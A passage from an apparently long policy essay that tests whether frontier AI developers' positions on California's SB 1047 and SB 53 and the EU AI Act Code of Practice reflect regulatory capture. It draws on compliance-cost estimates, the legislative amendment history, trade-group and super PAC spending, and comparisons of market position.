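| AI Act, 10^25 operations | July 2025 | About 5 to 15 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Many of the Code's smaller European signatories |
| SB 53, 10^26 operations | 2025 | Three models by one count, with OpenAI and xAI among the developers | Nearly everyone else |
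| SB 53, $500 million in revenue | 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, and xAI with its affiliates | Startups, including well-funded ones with few sales |

xAI is the least obvious entry in the last row. Its own sales might have left it below $500 million, but the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, adds the revenue of any company under common control. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X probably earned well over $500 million on its own.

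Few companies, if any, were in SB 53's lighter tier when it passed, because the tier covers only companies that train one of the world's largest models while earning $500 million or less. A new laboratory with rich investors and no product could qualify, and that is the kind of entrant an established developer might fear. SB 53 requires only short reports from such a company, whereas SB 1047 had no revenue test and would have imposed all of its duties on it.

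SB 1047 was therefore better suited to protective capture than SB 53. This weakens the theory, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only cautious approval.

### What compliance might cost

California's fiscal analyses cover the state's costs but not the companies'. According to the Legislature's August 2025 analysis, the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million.

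Companies and campaigners have mostly described the rules' burden in general terms rather than with figures. Anthropic wrote of a "reasonable burden" in 2024, and Encode (2025), in a letter for the sponsors of SB 53, called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

The most detailed published estimate is The Future Society's. It priced an early and demanding version of the AI Act, the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, and not the final Act or the Code. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed:

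- about €644,000 for five extra staff, who would spend a little over five months on internal tests;
- about €410,000 for outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

Compliance would cost about €1.4 million in total, or 0.07 percent of the nearly €2 billion that The Future Society thought a company would need to invest in such a model. For a model of 10^24 operations, it would cost about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of the investment. The Future Society argued from these figures that Europe could afford stricter rules.

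The figures also support the critics' argument about fixed costs. The investment in the larger model is about 33 times that in the smaller one, while its compliance costs are only about 70 percent higher. Compliance costs are small relative to investment in both cases, but the proportion is much higher for the smaller developer.

The percentages are probably too low, because The Future Society assumed that a company buys all its chips, and it counted the whole purchase as investment in one model. The same €1.4 million would be about 1.6 percent of SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in rented computing.

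Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, reached a lower figure in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act, a bill much like California's, and estimate the work it would create. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The bill he described required outside audits, which SB 53 does not, so SB 53 should take less work. But language models' guesses are weak evidence, and *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from AEI, which also published Rinehart's article, describes compliance estimates in general as "notoriously unreliable".

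Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The estimate does not cover general-purpose models.

The table shows these estimates as shares of revenue for two hypothetical developers. The calculations use assumed rates of $200 per hour of staff time and $1.10 per euro.

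| Cost or penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first year, highest estimate | $562,000 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| German estimate for a high-risk system, first year | $600,000 | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Draft Article 28b, one model of 10^26 operations | $1.6 million | 0.31% | 0.03% |
| The same for four models a year (assumed number) | $6.2 million | 1.2% | 0.12% |
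| Deliberately high case: 50 staff at $400,000 each (assumed) | $20 million | 4% | 0.4% |
| Largest SB 53 penalty for one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Largest AI Act fine | $16.5 million or $150 million | 3.3% | 3% |

None of the estimates covers the cost of SB 53 or the final Code, so the table is useful only for orders of magnitude. The estimates also leave out the cost of delay. If a rule held back a new model for two months, the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. SB 1047 might have caused such a delay because it would have banned risky releases, which SB 53 does not do.

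Even the high case is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A €1.4 million compliance bill would deter a company from investing €2 billion in a model only if it expected to earn almost nothing on the investment. For a company whose revenue had just passed $500 million, compliance costs of 4 percent of revenue would be annoying and could slow hiring, but they would still be minor next to the cost of training the models.

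The penalties differ far more than the compliance costs do. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue earns in less than two hours. Paying it could cost that developer less than complying, though penalties can add up across violations and a lawsuit by the Attorney General would attract publicity. The EU's maximum for the same company is 150 times as high, at 3 percent of revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the EU maximum is slightly more than 3 percent, because the Act's ceiling is never lower than €15 million.

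### Indirect costs for smaller companies

Critics can accept all these figures and still argue that safety rules hurt small companies they don't cover, because a startup may expect the law to reach it later. The statute's findings give this worry some support. They state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

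But the California Legislature would have to pass that additional law. Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine who counted as a large developer, though only among well-resourced companies at the frontier. The final version only lets the Department of Technology make recommendations. Cheaper computing may bring more startups above 10^26 operations, but those with revenue of $500 million or less would have only the lighter duties.

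The worry is more reasonable in Europe. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that within a few years there could be hundreds of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, far more than the handful they wrote the chapter for. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, or to give companies a fast way to show that their model was not at the frontier. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and may exempt them from some reporting. That helps a little, but a small company above the threshold still has to assess and reduce the risks.

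A second complaint is about fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that used for the original training run, as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) points out. A startup that adapts somebody else's enormous model might fear that it inherits the total. On the most natural reading it doesn't, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and a startup that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a model has not used 10^26 operations. If a court disagreed, the startup would probably still be in the lighter tier. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it went further by also covering smaller models that a developer derives from a large one.

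Investors' caution is harder to answer, because an investor who misreads a law may still refuse to fund a startup. Andreessen Horowitz's warnings could even have caused some of the caution the firm predicted. But nobody seems to have measured a fall in funding after either California bill, and a large developer could hardly count on its rivals' investors misunderstanding the law. SB 53 could also help startups. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Encode expected to help smaller startups and university researchers, though the state has to find the money first.

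Limits on open weights could hurt startups that build on free models. This was a fair objection to SB 1047 and still is to parts of the EU's rules, where developers of open-weight models have more trouble with monitoring. The objection is weak against SB 53, which imposes no duty of care over copies of a model and requires the same transparency report for open and closed releases.

The most explicit request to regulate small developers came from opponents of SB 53. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the bill's $500 million threshold and asked for it to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the letter in its September analysis.

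This looks like protective capture, and it has had too little attention. If the legislature had agreed, small frontier developers would have lost their lighter treatment. But the three groups were opposing the bill, and the same letter asked for weaker penalties, at least 60 days to correct violations and more protection for trade secrets. They may have pointed out the gap mainly to make the bill look badly designed. Their argument also had independent support from Bommasani and colleagues, who had warned California against thresholds based on a developer's size alone. The letter is some evidence of a wish to burden entrants, but it can't explain why any company supported SB 53, because it came from the bill's opponents.

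### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025. In its analysis six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed since July and said this was done "to address opposition concerns".

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, was one of the opponents. Readers can compare the requests in its 21 August letter (Business Software Alliance, 2025) with what changed 15 days later.

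| Subject | July version | September version | The Alliance's August letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Called them premature |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Did not object to the line |
| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Did not discuss penalties |
| Access to or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised access was an incident | Only if it causes death or injury | Objected that a harmless clerical error would count |
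| Loss of control | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury | Called the incident definition too broad |
| Reaching a dangerous capability for the first time | An incident | Not an incident | Called the underlying terms vague |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries for the state | Warned that published safety plans could help attackers |
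| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | Called it unreasonable |

The Alliance got what it wanted on audits and much of the incident definition, but not on the 15-day deadline or the publication of safety frameworks. The timing of the changes and their overlap with its requests suggest that its letter may have influenced them. However, other groups had made similar complaints, and the penalty fell tenfold even though the letter did not ask for that.

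Unlike the other changes, the higher revenue threshold helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which are potential rivals of the leading developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed the $100 million threshold in July "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". OpenAI asked in August for smaller developers to be exempt, and Amodei later said Anthropic had supported the exemption. Neither position makes sense as an attempt to burden new competitors.

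Nearly all the other changes helped every large developer. Dropping the audits saved Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta the same kind of expense and left nobody outside the companies with a legal duty to check whether they followed their own frameworks. The state can still sue a company that doesn't follow its framework, but without an auditor it is less likely to find out.

The Alliance made a respectable argument against the audits, writing that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The committee had accepted this in July, which is why it delayed the requirement until 2030. The shortage of auditors and standards in 2025 is a weak reason to delete a duty that would not have started for more than four years.

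The smaller penalty made enforcement less credible. Encode had written in August that a single successful case would more than recover the state's costs, which was plausible when the maximum penalty was $10 million. With a $1 million maximum, California would need to collect two maximum penalties each year to cover what the Department of Justice had expected to spend.

The narrower incident definition mattered within a year, when the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. The July 2025 wording also counted property damage or loss, which would have given California a better argument for demanding a report, although a court might not treat copied data as lost property.

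Keeping the internal-use assessments confidential is easier to defend, since a detailed account of how a model evades its controls could help an attacker. The state still receives summaries, but SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so the public can't compare them with a company's public statements.

Some changes weakened the bill, but at least one strengthened it. In July the legislature lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the final law kept the lower threshold.

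Whether the narrowing counts as capture that weakens rules depends on what the public interest required. The advice of Bommasani and colleagues is an unusually good benchmark because they wrote it before the amendments and took no position on the bill. They wanted more outside assessment, and the committee acknowledged that the deleted audits had matched that aim. On audits, the legislature moved away from independent advice and towards the industry's request. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether the industry caused the change. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, and legislators may have preferred a weaker law to a second veto.

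New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to lower the penalties and replace the bill's computing-cost threshold with a $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that these amendments brought the law closer to SB 53. Because SB 53 became New York's model, opponents who weakened it may have weakened New York's law too.

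### Changes between drafts of the Code

The Code went through several drafts over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society groups and independent experts. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but did not say which group had asked for which change. In their statement on the third draft, in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they described the main work as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

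"Simplifying" can mean removing repetition or removing duties. The best-documented deletion is in the copyright chapter, where the final Code dropped the measure against memorisation inside a model. That helped every developer that trains on copyrighted work, whatever its size, so it would fit weakening capture better than protective capture. The chairs don't attribute the deletion to a company in their statements, and they could have dropped the measure without any lobbying because it was technically hard to carry out.

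The final version of the Code's safety chapter is still considerably more demanding than SB 53. A signatory must have a "state-of-the-art" framework, justify the level of risk it accepts, and estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a cybersecurity breach within 5 days and a death within 10 days. If companies did weaken the Code, they were less successful than the opponents of SB 53.

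### What would count as evidence of intent

The texts could allow protective capture mainly in the EU, and mostly in the future. If computing keeps getting cheaper, the 10^25 threshold will cover more small developers unless the Commission changes it. If a leading developer lobbied to keep the threshold low while doubting that the smaller models were dangerous, that would be good evidence of a protective motive. In California, similar evidence would be a supporter of SB 53 asking to lower the $500 million threshold or to extend the full duties to startups. An internal memo estimating how much a rule would cost rivals would be stronger evidence.

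SB 53's amendments are a more promising place to look for capture that weakened the rules for everyone. The most useful documents would be marked-up drafts, emails and meeting records from the weeks before 5 September 2025, showing who proposed each deletion and what they told legislators in private. A company's request to remove the audit requirement would be stronger evidence of capture if its own staff thought the audits were workable, or if it praised outside assessment in public while asking legislators to remove it. OpenAI publicly accepted compulsory audits in July 2026, ten months after California dropped them, so it would be useful to know what the company was saying about them in August 2025.

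## What the companies did through trade groups, lobbying and election money

A company can write a friendly public letter about a law while its trade association, lobbyists or political donations work against it. Meta did something close to this with SB 53. Anthropic's donations mostly match what it said in public. OpenAI is harder to judge because the money came from its president and investors, not the company.

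### Trade associations

Trade associations criticized SB 1047 well before Meta, Google and OpenAI wrote their own letters. On 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition letter to the same committee, arguing that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that another state law would add confusion (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI made much the same argument five months later.

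The August amendments did not win these groups over. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. It called the requirements premature and feared they would deter small firms from building on open-source models. In an alert dated 23 August and published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024), a coalition warned Assembly members that the bill's effects went "far beyond" large technology companies. At least eight organisations signed another veto request on 28 August (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

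| Group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed; signed the veto request of 28 August | Opposed; asked for a veto |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended; later asked for a veto |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Led a coalition against it | Opposed unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
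| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Signed the veto request of 28 August | Opposed |
| NetChoice | Signed the veto request of 28 August | Not on the Assembly committee's list |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Asked for a veto | Not on the Assembly committee's list |

News reports identify only some of the trade groups' members. Google, Amazon and Meta belonged to the Chamber of Progress, and OpenAI and Microsoft belonged to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed SB 53. Lima-Strong reported that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had some of the leading developers as members when they asked Newsom to veto SB 53. Only dated membership lists would show who belonged to TechNet or the California Chamber of Commerce when each letter went out, or whether Anthropic and xAI belonged to any of these groups.

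Membership in a trade group is, alone, weak evidence of a company's view. An association has to satisfy many members, and a company may pay its dues for help with tax or privacy law while disagreeing with the association's position on AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

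But a company that disagrees with its association can say so. Meta spoke well of SB 53 in September 2025 but did not publicly object to the Chamber of Progress's request for a veto. OpenAI's position differed less from its association's, since OpenAI never endorsed the bill before it passed and had asked for relief from most of it.

In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked, among other things, that SB 53 state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. The request resembles Meta's old complaint about open weights. Meta may have asked for it, but any company that lets customers adapt its models could have wanted it too.

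The associations' conduct fits poorly with protective capture. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists SB 1047's opponents and quotes one of them, Freedom with AI, calling the bill a "play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models in the lead". Google, one of the biggest of those corporations, was a member of Chamber of Progress, so if it expected to gain from the bill, it was helping to pay for the campaign against it.

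### What lobbying disclosures can and cannot show

Microsoft was publicly silent on SB 1047, but LAist reported that it sent lawmakers a lengthy letter about the bill, as Meta and Google did. LAist described the technology giants as vocal opponents.

Official disclosures can't show how hard each company fought, because they don't reveal what it spent on SB 1047, SB 53 or the Code. In California, a company that employs lobbyists reports every quarter which bills it lobbied on and how much it paid in total, but it doesn't have to say how much it spent on each bill or which side it took. Federal reports give one total per quarter and a list of issues. The EU's transparency register gives a yearly cost range for all of a company's lobbying of EU institutions.

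The California reports are still worth checking because they can show that a company lobbied on a bill it said nothing about in public. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon listed SB 53 in their reports, they weren't indifferent to it, although the reports wouldn't show what the companies asked for.

Federal lobbying totals are easier to find but less relevant. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and March 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm. Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and competition, so these totals are very weak evidence of its views on AI safety. They also exclude lobbying in Sacramento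 and Brussels.

### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption could make SB 53 irrelevant without anyone repealing it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Four months later the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

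A company's position on federal preemption is a good check on its public statements about state laws. If it expects Congress to override SB 53, it can praise the law without expecting to be bound by it. What the company wants in place of the state law matters most. The ten-year moratorium contained no federal safety duties for developers, so a company that supported it was asking for less regulation, even if it argued for consistent rules. Protective capture also doesn't explain support for the moratorium well, since the moratorium would have freed the company's rivals from state rules too.

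Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, Dario Amodei called it too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. Eight months later, the company gave money to a group that opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. These positions are consistent with its endorsement of SB 53.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. This was an even clearer request for weaker rules than its August letter to Newsom. In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) still described the company as favoring only federal regulation, but within a month OpenAI was calling for similar state laws that Congress could later adopt.

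Meta's position is less well documented. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Meta's public complaints about a patchwork of state rules. If the report is right, Meta called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation three months after trying to stop California from enforcing laws of that kind. It would also make Microsoft's and Amazon's silence on SB 53 look less neutral.

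xAI attacked state laws in court, but its lawsuits don't show that it wants SB 53 displaced.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz's Collin McCune said recent talks with the House and Senate about a federal AI standard were encouraging, Lima-Strong reported. The firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and had already spent money promoting its view on AI regulation.

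### Whose money went where

Most of the election money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The table lists the companies' own money separately from money given by their executives and investors.

| Donor | Kind of money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, in February and July 2026 |
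| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | A super PAC in the Public First network | $1 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI through their firm | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Meta | Company | American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million, in September 2025 |
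| Meta | Company | Its California committee | $20 million, in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, who runs xAI | Personal | Efforts to support Republicans in Texas | About $224 million in the 2026 elections |

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One arm backs Democrats and another backs Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Its affiliates may account for the difference.

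The network, which OpenAI's president had helped fund, spent more than $8.1 million in June 2026 to defeat Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53. In July, OpenAI publicly praised the act and welcomed New York's progress towards common state rules.

Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, and OpenAI has stressed that it is independent of Leading the Future. But the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's global policy chief was involved in conceiving the group. That description fits Chris Lehane, who has made OpenAI's case for stricter rules in 2026. Even so, not every decision by Leading the Future should be treated as OpenAI's, because Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave much more than Brockman did.

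The network's programme is close to what OpenAI wanted in 2025 but contradicts much of what OpenAI has asked for since. Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September 2026, the month OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He may have changed his mind about regulation or decided that the network was wasting his money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

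OpenAI's record therefore gives some reason to doubt its public support for state laws. I would put more weight on what the company does about preemption in the next Congress than on its president's donations or its blog posts.

### Anthropic and Public First

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It said it was giving the money because it wanted transparency rules, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws without stronger federal safeguards. It wanted the transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, the same position it took on SB 53.

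Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said transparency was no longer enough (Anthropic, 2026). It now wanted independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments to slow or block a release. These demands go well beyond SB 53, and a power to block releases could hurt rivals as well as Anthropic. But Anthropic was at least publicly asking for the same policies it was paying others to promote.

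Anthropic said in July that Public First Action could use neither donation from the company to influence an election, but the gifts could still help campaigns indirectly. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, other donors' money can go to campaigns, and Public First Action is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic's February announcement doesn't mention the restriction, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported at the time that the money would back candidates.

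Anthropic had also given only $20 million of the more than $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Many of the other donors are anonymous. Nonprofits of this kind don't have to name their donors, so the public knows the size of Anthropic's gifts only because Anthropic announced them.

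Public First's super PACs spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Stan's figures for the two networks add up to about $23 million, while *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total at $21.3 million, based on federal records. Public First also sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

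A critic could see this as a reward for the author of a law that suits Anthropic, but it could as easily be ordinary support for a politician who shares the group's aims. Anthropic had also refused to support a version of one of Wiener's bills. Overall, Anthropic's conduct matches its public position on state laws more closely than any other large developer's does.

### Meta's own committees

Meta used company money, so the spending can be attributed to the company rather than to an executive acting alone. Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, relays Politico's account of the official filings. Federal tax forms showed that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states. California filings showed that it gave $20 million to a committee led by Brian Rice, Meta's vice president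 of public policy. The $65 million total is about eleven times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

Meta made the $45 million donation in September 2025, the same month it called SB 53 "a positive step". It set up both committees while complaining that California was preparing burdensome technology laws. The committees spent little that year and held most of the money for the 2026 elections. Meta later added two more committees, one for each party. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported early spending in Texas and Illinois and attributed it to Meta's worry about inconsistent state rules.

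Meta's spending matches its opposition to SB 1047 and the EU Code, and is a strong reason to give its praise for SB 53 less weight. It doesn't prove that Meta opposed SB 53 in particular, because a company can accept one light law and still spend heavily to prevent stricter ones, as weakening capture would predict.

### Musk's donations

Musk's spending was much larger but less informative. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. He used his own money and has political interests well beyond AI, including Tesla and SpaceX, so his donations neither support nor contradict xAI's signature on the Code's safety chapter.

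### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Sledge found that, as of a week before the vote, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had put most of their effort into primaries. Opposition to data centers had made the industry unpopular by the autumn, which probably explains some of their caution in the general election.

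*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election. Graham lost, as did Republicans the network backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat the network had supported in the primaries, kept his seat.

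Public First had mixed results too. Several Republicans it supported lost, and Bores had already lost his primary. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation in that district. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

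These results don't show why anyone donated. National politics probably decided most of the races, and both networks backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. But election money can influence lawmakers who fear that a rich group will target them next. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups get much of their power in Congress from this fear, and that their losses have reduced it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which finished with just over $20 million in the bank and has said it will spend again in 2028.

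## Whether the positions line up with market position

If protective capture explains these companies' positions, the stronger of any two companies should usually be more supportive of regulation. The evidence for this depends on how one measures strength. By revenue, the prediction failed for SB 1047 in every pair of companies whose positions differed. By the quality of each company's best model, it held in every such pair in August 2024 but in fewer than half by the day of the veto, less than six weeks later, even though no company had changed its position.

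### How to measure a company's strength

Revenue is probably the most relevant measure for the capture explanation, because a company with more revenue can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily. The Information reported in June 2024 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $3.4 billion, and OpenAI told CNBC a year later that it had reached $10 billion. Anthropic said its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August, so it was probably well under $1 billion in the summer of 2024.

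The market positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are harder to measure, because these companies report revenue from AI models together with revenue from advertising, software and cloud computing. Their total revenue shows what they could afford, but not how much they stood to gain or lose in the AI market. xAI and Mistral are private and publish few figures.

The companies also count users differently. OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google and Meta report monthly users, and a monthly count is higher for the same product. Many of Meta's users come across its assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram and may never have chosen to use it.

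Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures model capability by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and gives more weight to performance on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 7 points is roughly six months of progress. Epoch calculated the 2024 scores later, and executives at the time may have ranked the models differently.

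### SB 1047 in August 2024

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Annualised AI revenue | Users | Best model and index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | About $3.4 billion | 200 million a week | GPT-4o, 129.1 |
| Google | Opposed | Not separable | Not published | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.1 |
| Meta | Opposed | Not separable | 400 million a month | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.0 |
| Anthropic | Conditional support | Under $1 billion | Not published | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
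| xAI | Support, from Musk personally | Not published | Not published | Grok-2, 130.8 (December version) |
| Microsoft | No public position | Not separable | Not comparable | Relied mainly on OpenAI's models |
| Amazon | No position in its own name | Not separable | Not comparable | Sold other companies' models beside its own |
| Mistral | No known position | Not published | Not published | Mistral Large 2, 127.5 |

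OpenAI had the largest known AI revenue and opposed the bill. Anthropic earned less than a third as much and leaned towards supporting it. Judged by revenue, this is the opposite of what protective capture predicts.

Five companies had a clear enough position to compare, which gives ten pairs. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so the three pairs among them can't test the prediction. In each of the other seven pairs, one company was more supportive, and the prediction holds if that company also had the stronger market position. In the table below, Musk's post stands for xAI's position and ranks as firmer support than Anthropic's letter. The table compares total company revenue because Google's and Meta's AI revenue isn't known.

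| More supportive company | Less supportive company | Better model in August | Better model on 29 September | Larger revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic (fits) | OpenAI (misses) | OpenAI (misses) |
| Anthropic | Google | Anthropic (fits) | Google (misses) | Google (misses) |
| Anthropic | Meta | Anthropic (fits) | Anthropic (fits) | Meta (misses) |
| xAI | OpenAI | xAI (fits) | OpenAI (misses) | OpenAI (misses) |
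| xAI | Google | xAI (fits) | Google (misses) | Google (misses) |
| xAI | Meta | xAI (fits) | xAI (fits) | Meta (misses) |
| xAI | Anthropic | xAI (fits) | xAI (fits) | Anthropic, almost certainly (misses) |
| **Pairs that fit** | | **7 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **0 of 7** |

The September column differs because OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September (the better one scored 136.6) and Google released an improved Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September (132.7). OpenAI must have known roughly how good its new models were when it wrote to Wiener in August, three weeks before releasing them. If its executives did weigh their market position, they probably had something closer to the September ranking in mind.

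The perfect score in August is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for all five August models overlap. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest score, but its interval reaches 131.7, above the central estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Grok-2 score is for a version from December 2024, and the version that existed when Musk wrote his post may have been weaker.

The revenue result doesn't depend on such small differences or on including Google and Meta. Without those two companies, three pairs remain (OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Anthropic and xAI), and the prediction fails in all three.

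But the seven pairs are not independent evidence, because four of them involve xAI and would disappear if Musk had not posted. Suppose positions were unrelated to strength, and one "support", one "conditional support" and three "opposed" were assigned to the five companies at random. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to do this. One gives 7 out of 7 and another gives 0 out of 7, so chance alone would produce a perfect result in either direction one time in ten. Using several measures of strength, as in the table, makes it even more likely that at least one gives a perfect result by chance.

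The SB 1047 count can therefore show that the common claim about market leaders doesn't hold as a general rule, but not that smaller companies tend to favour regulation.

### The Code and SB 53 in 2025

By the summer of 2025 the companies' models differed more in capability, which makes them easier to compare. All eight companies had announced their decisions on the Code by 1 August. The table lists each company's best model on that date and any better one it released before Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September.

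| Company | The Code | SB 53 before the signing | Annualised AI revenue | Users | Best model and index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
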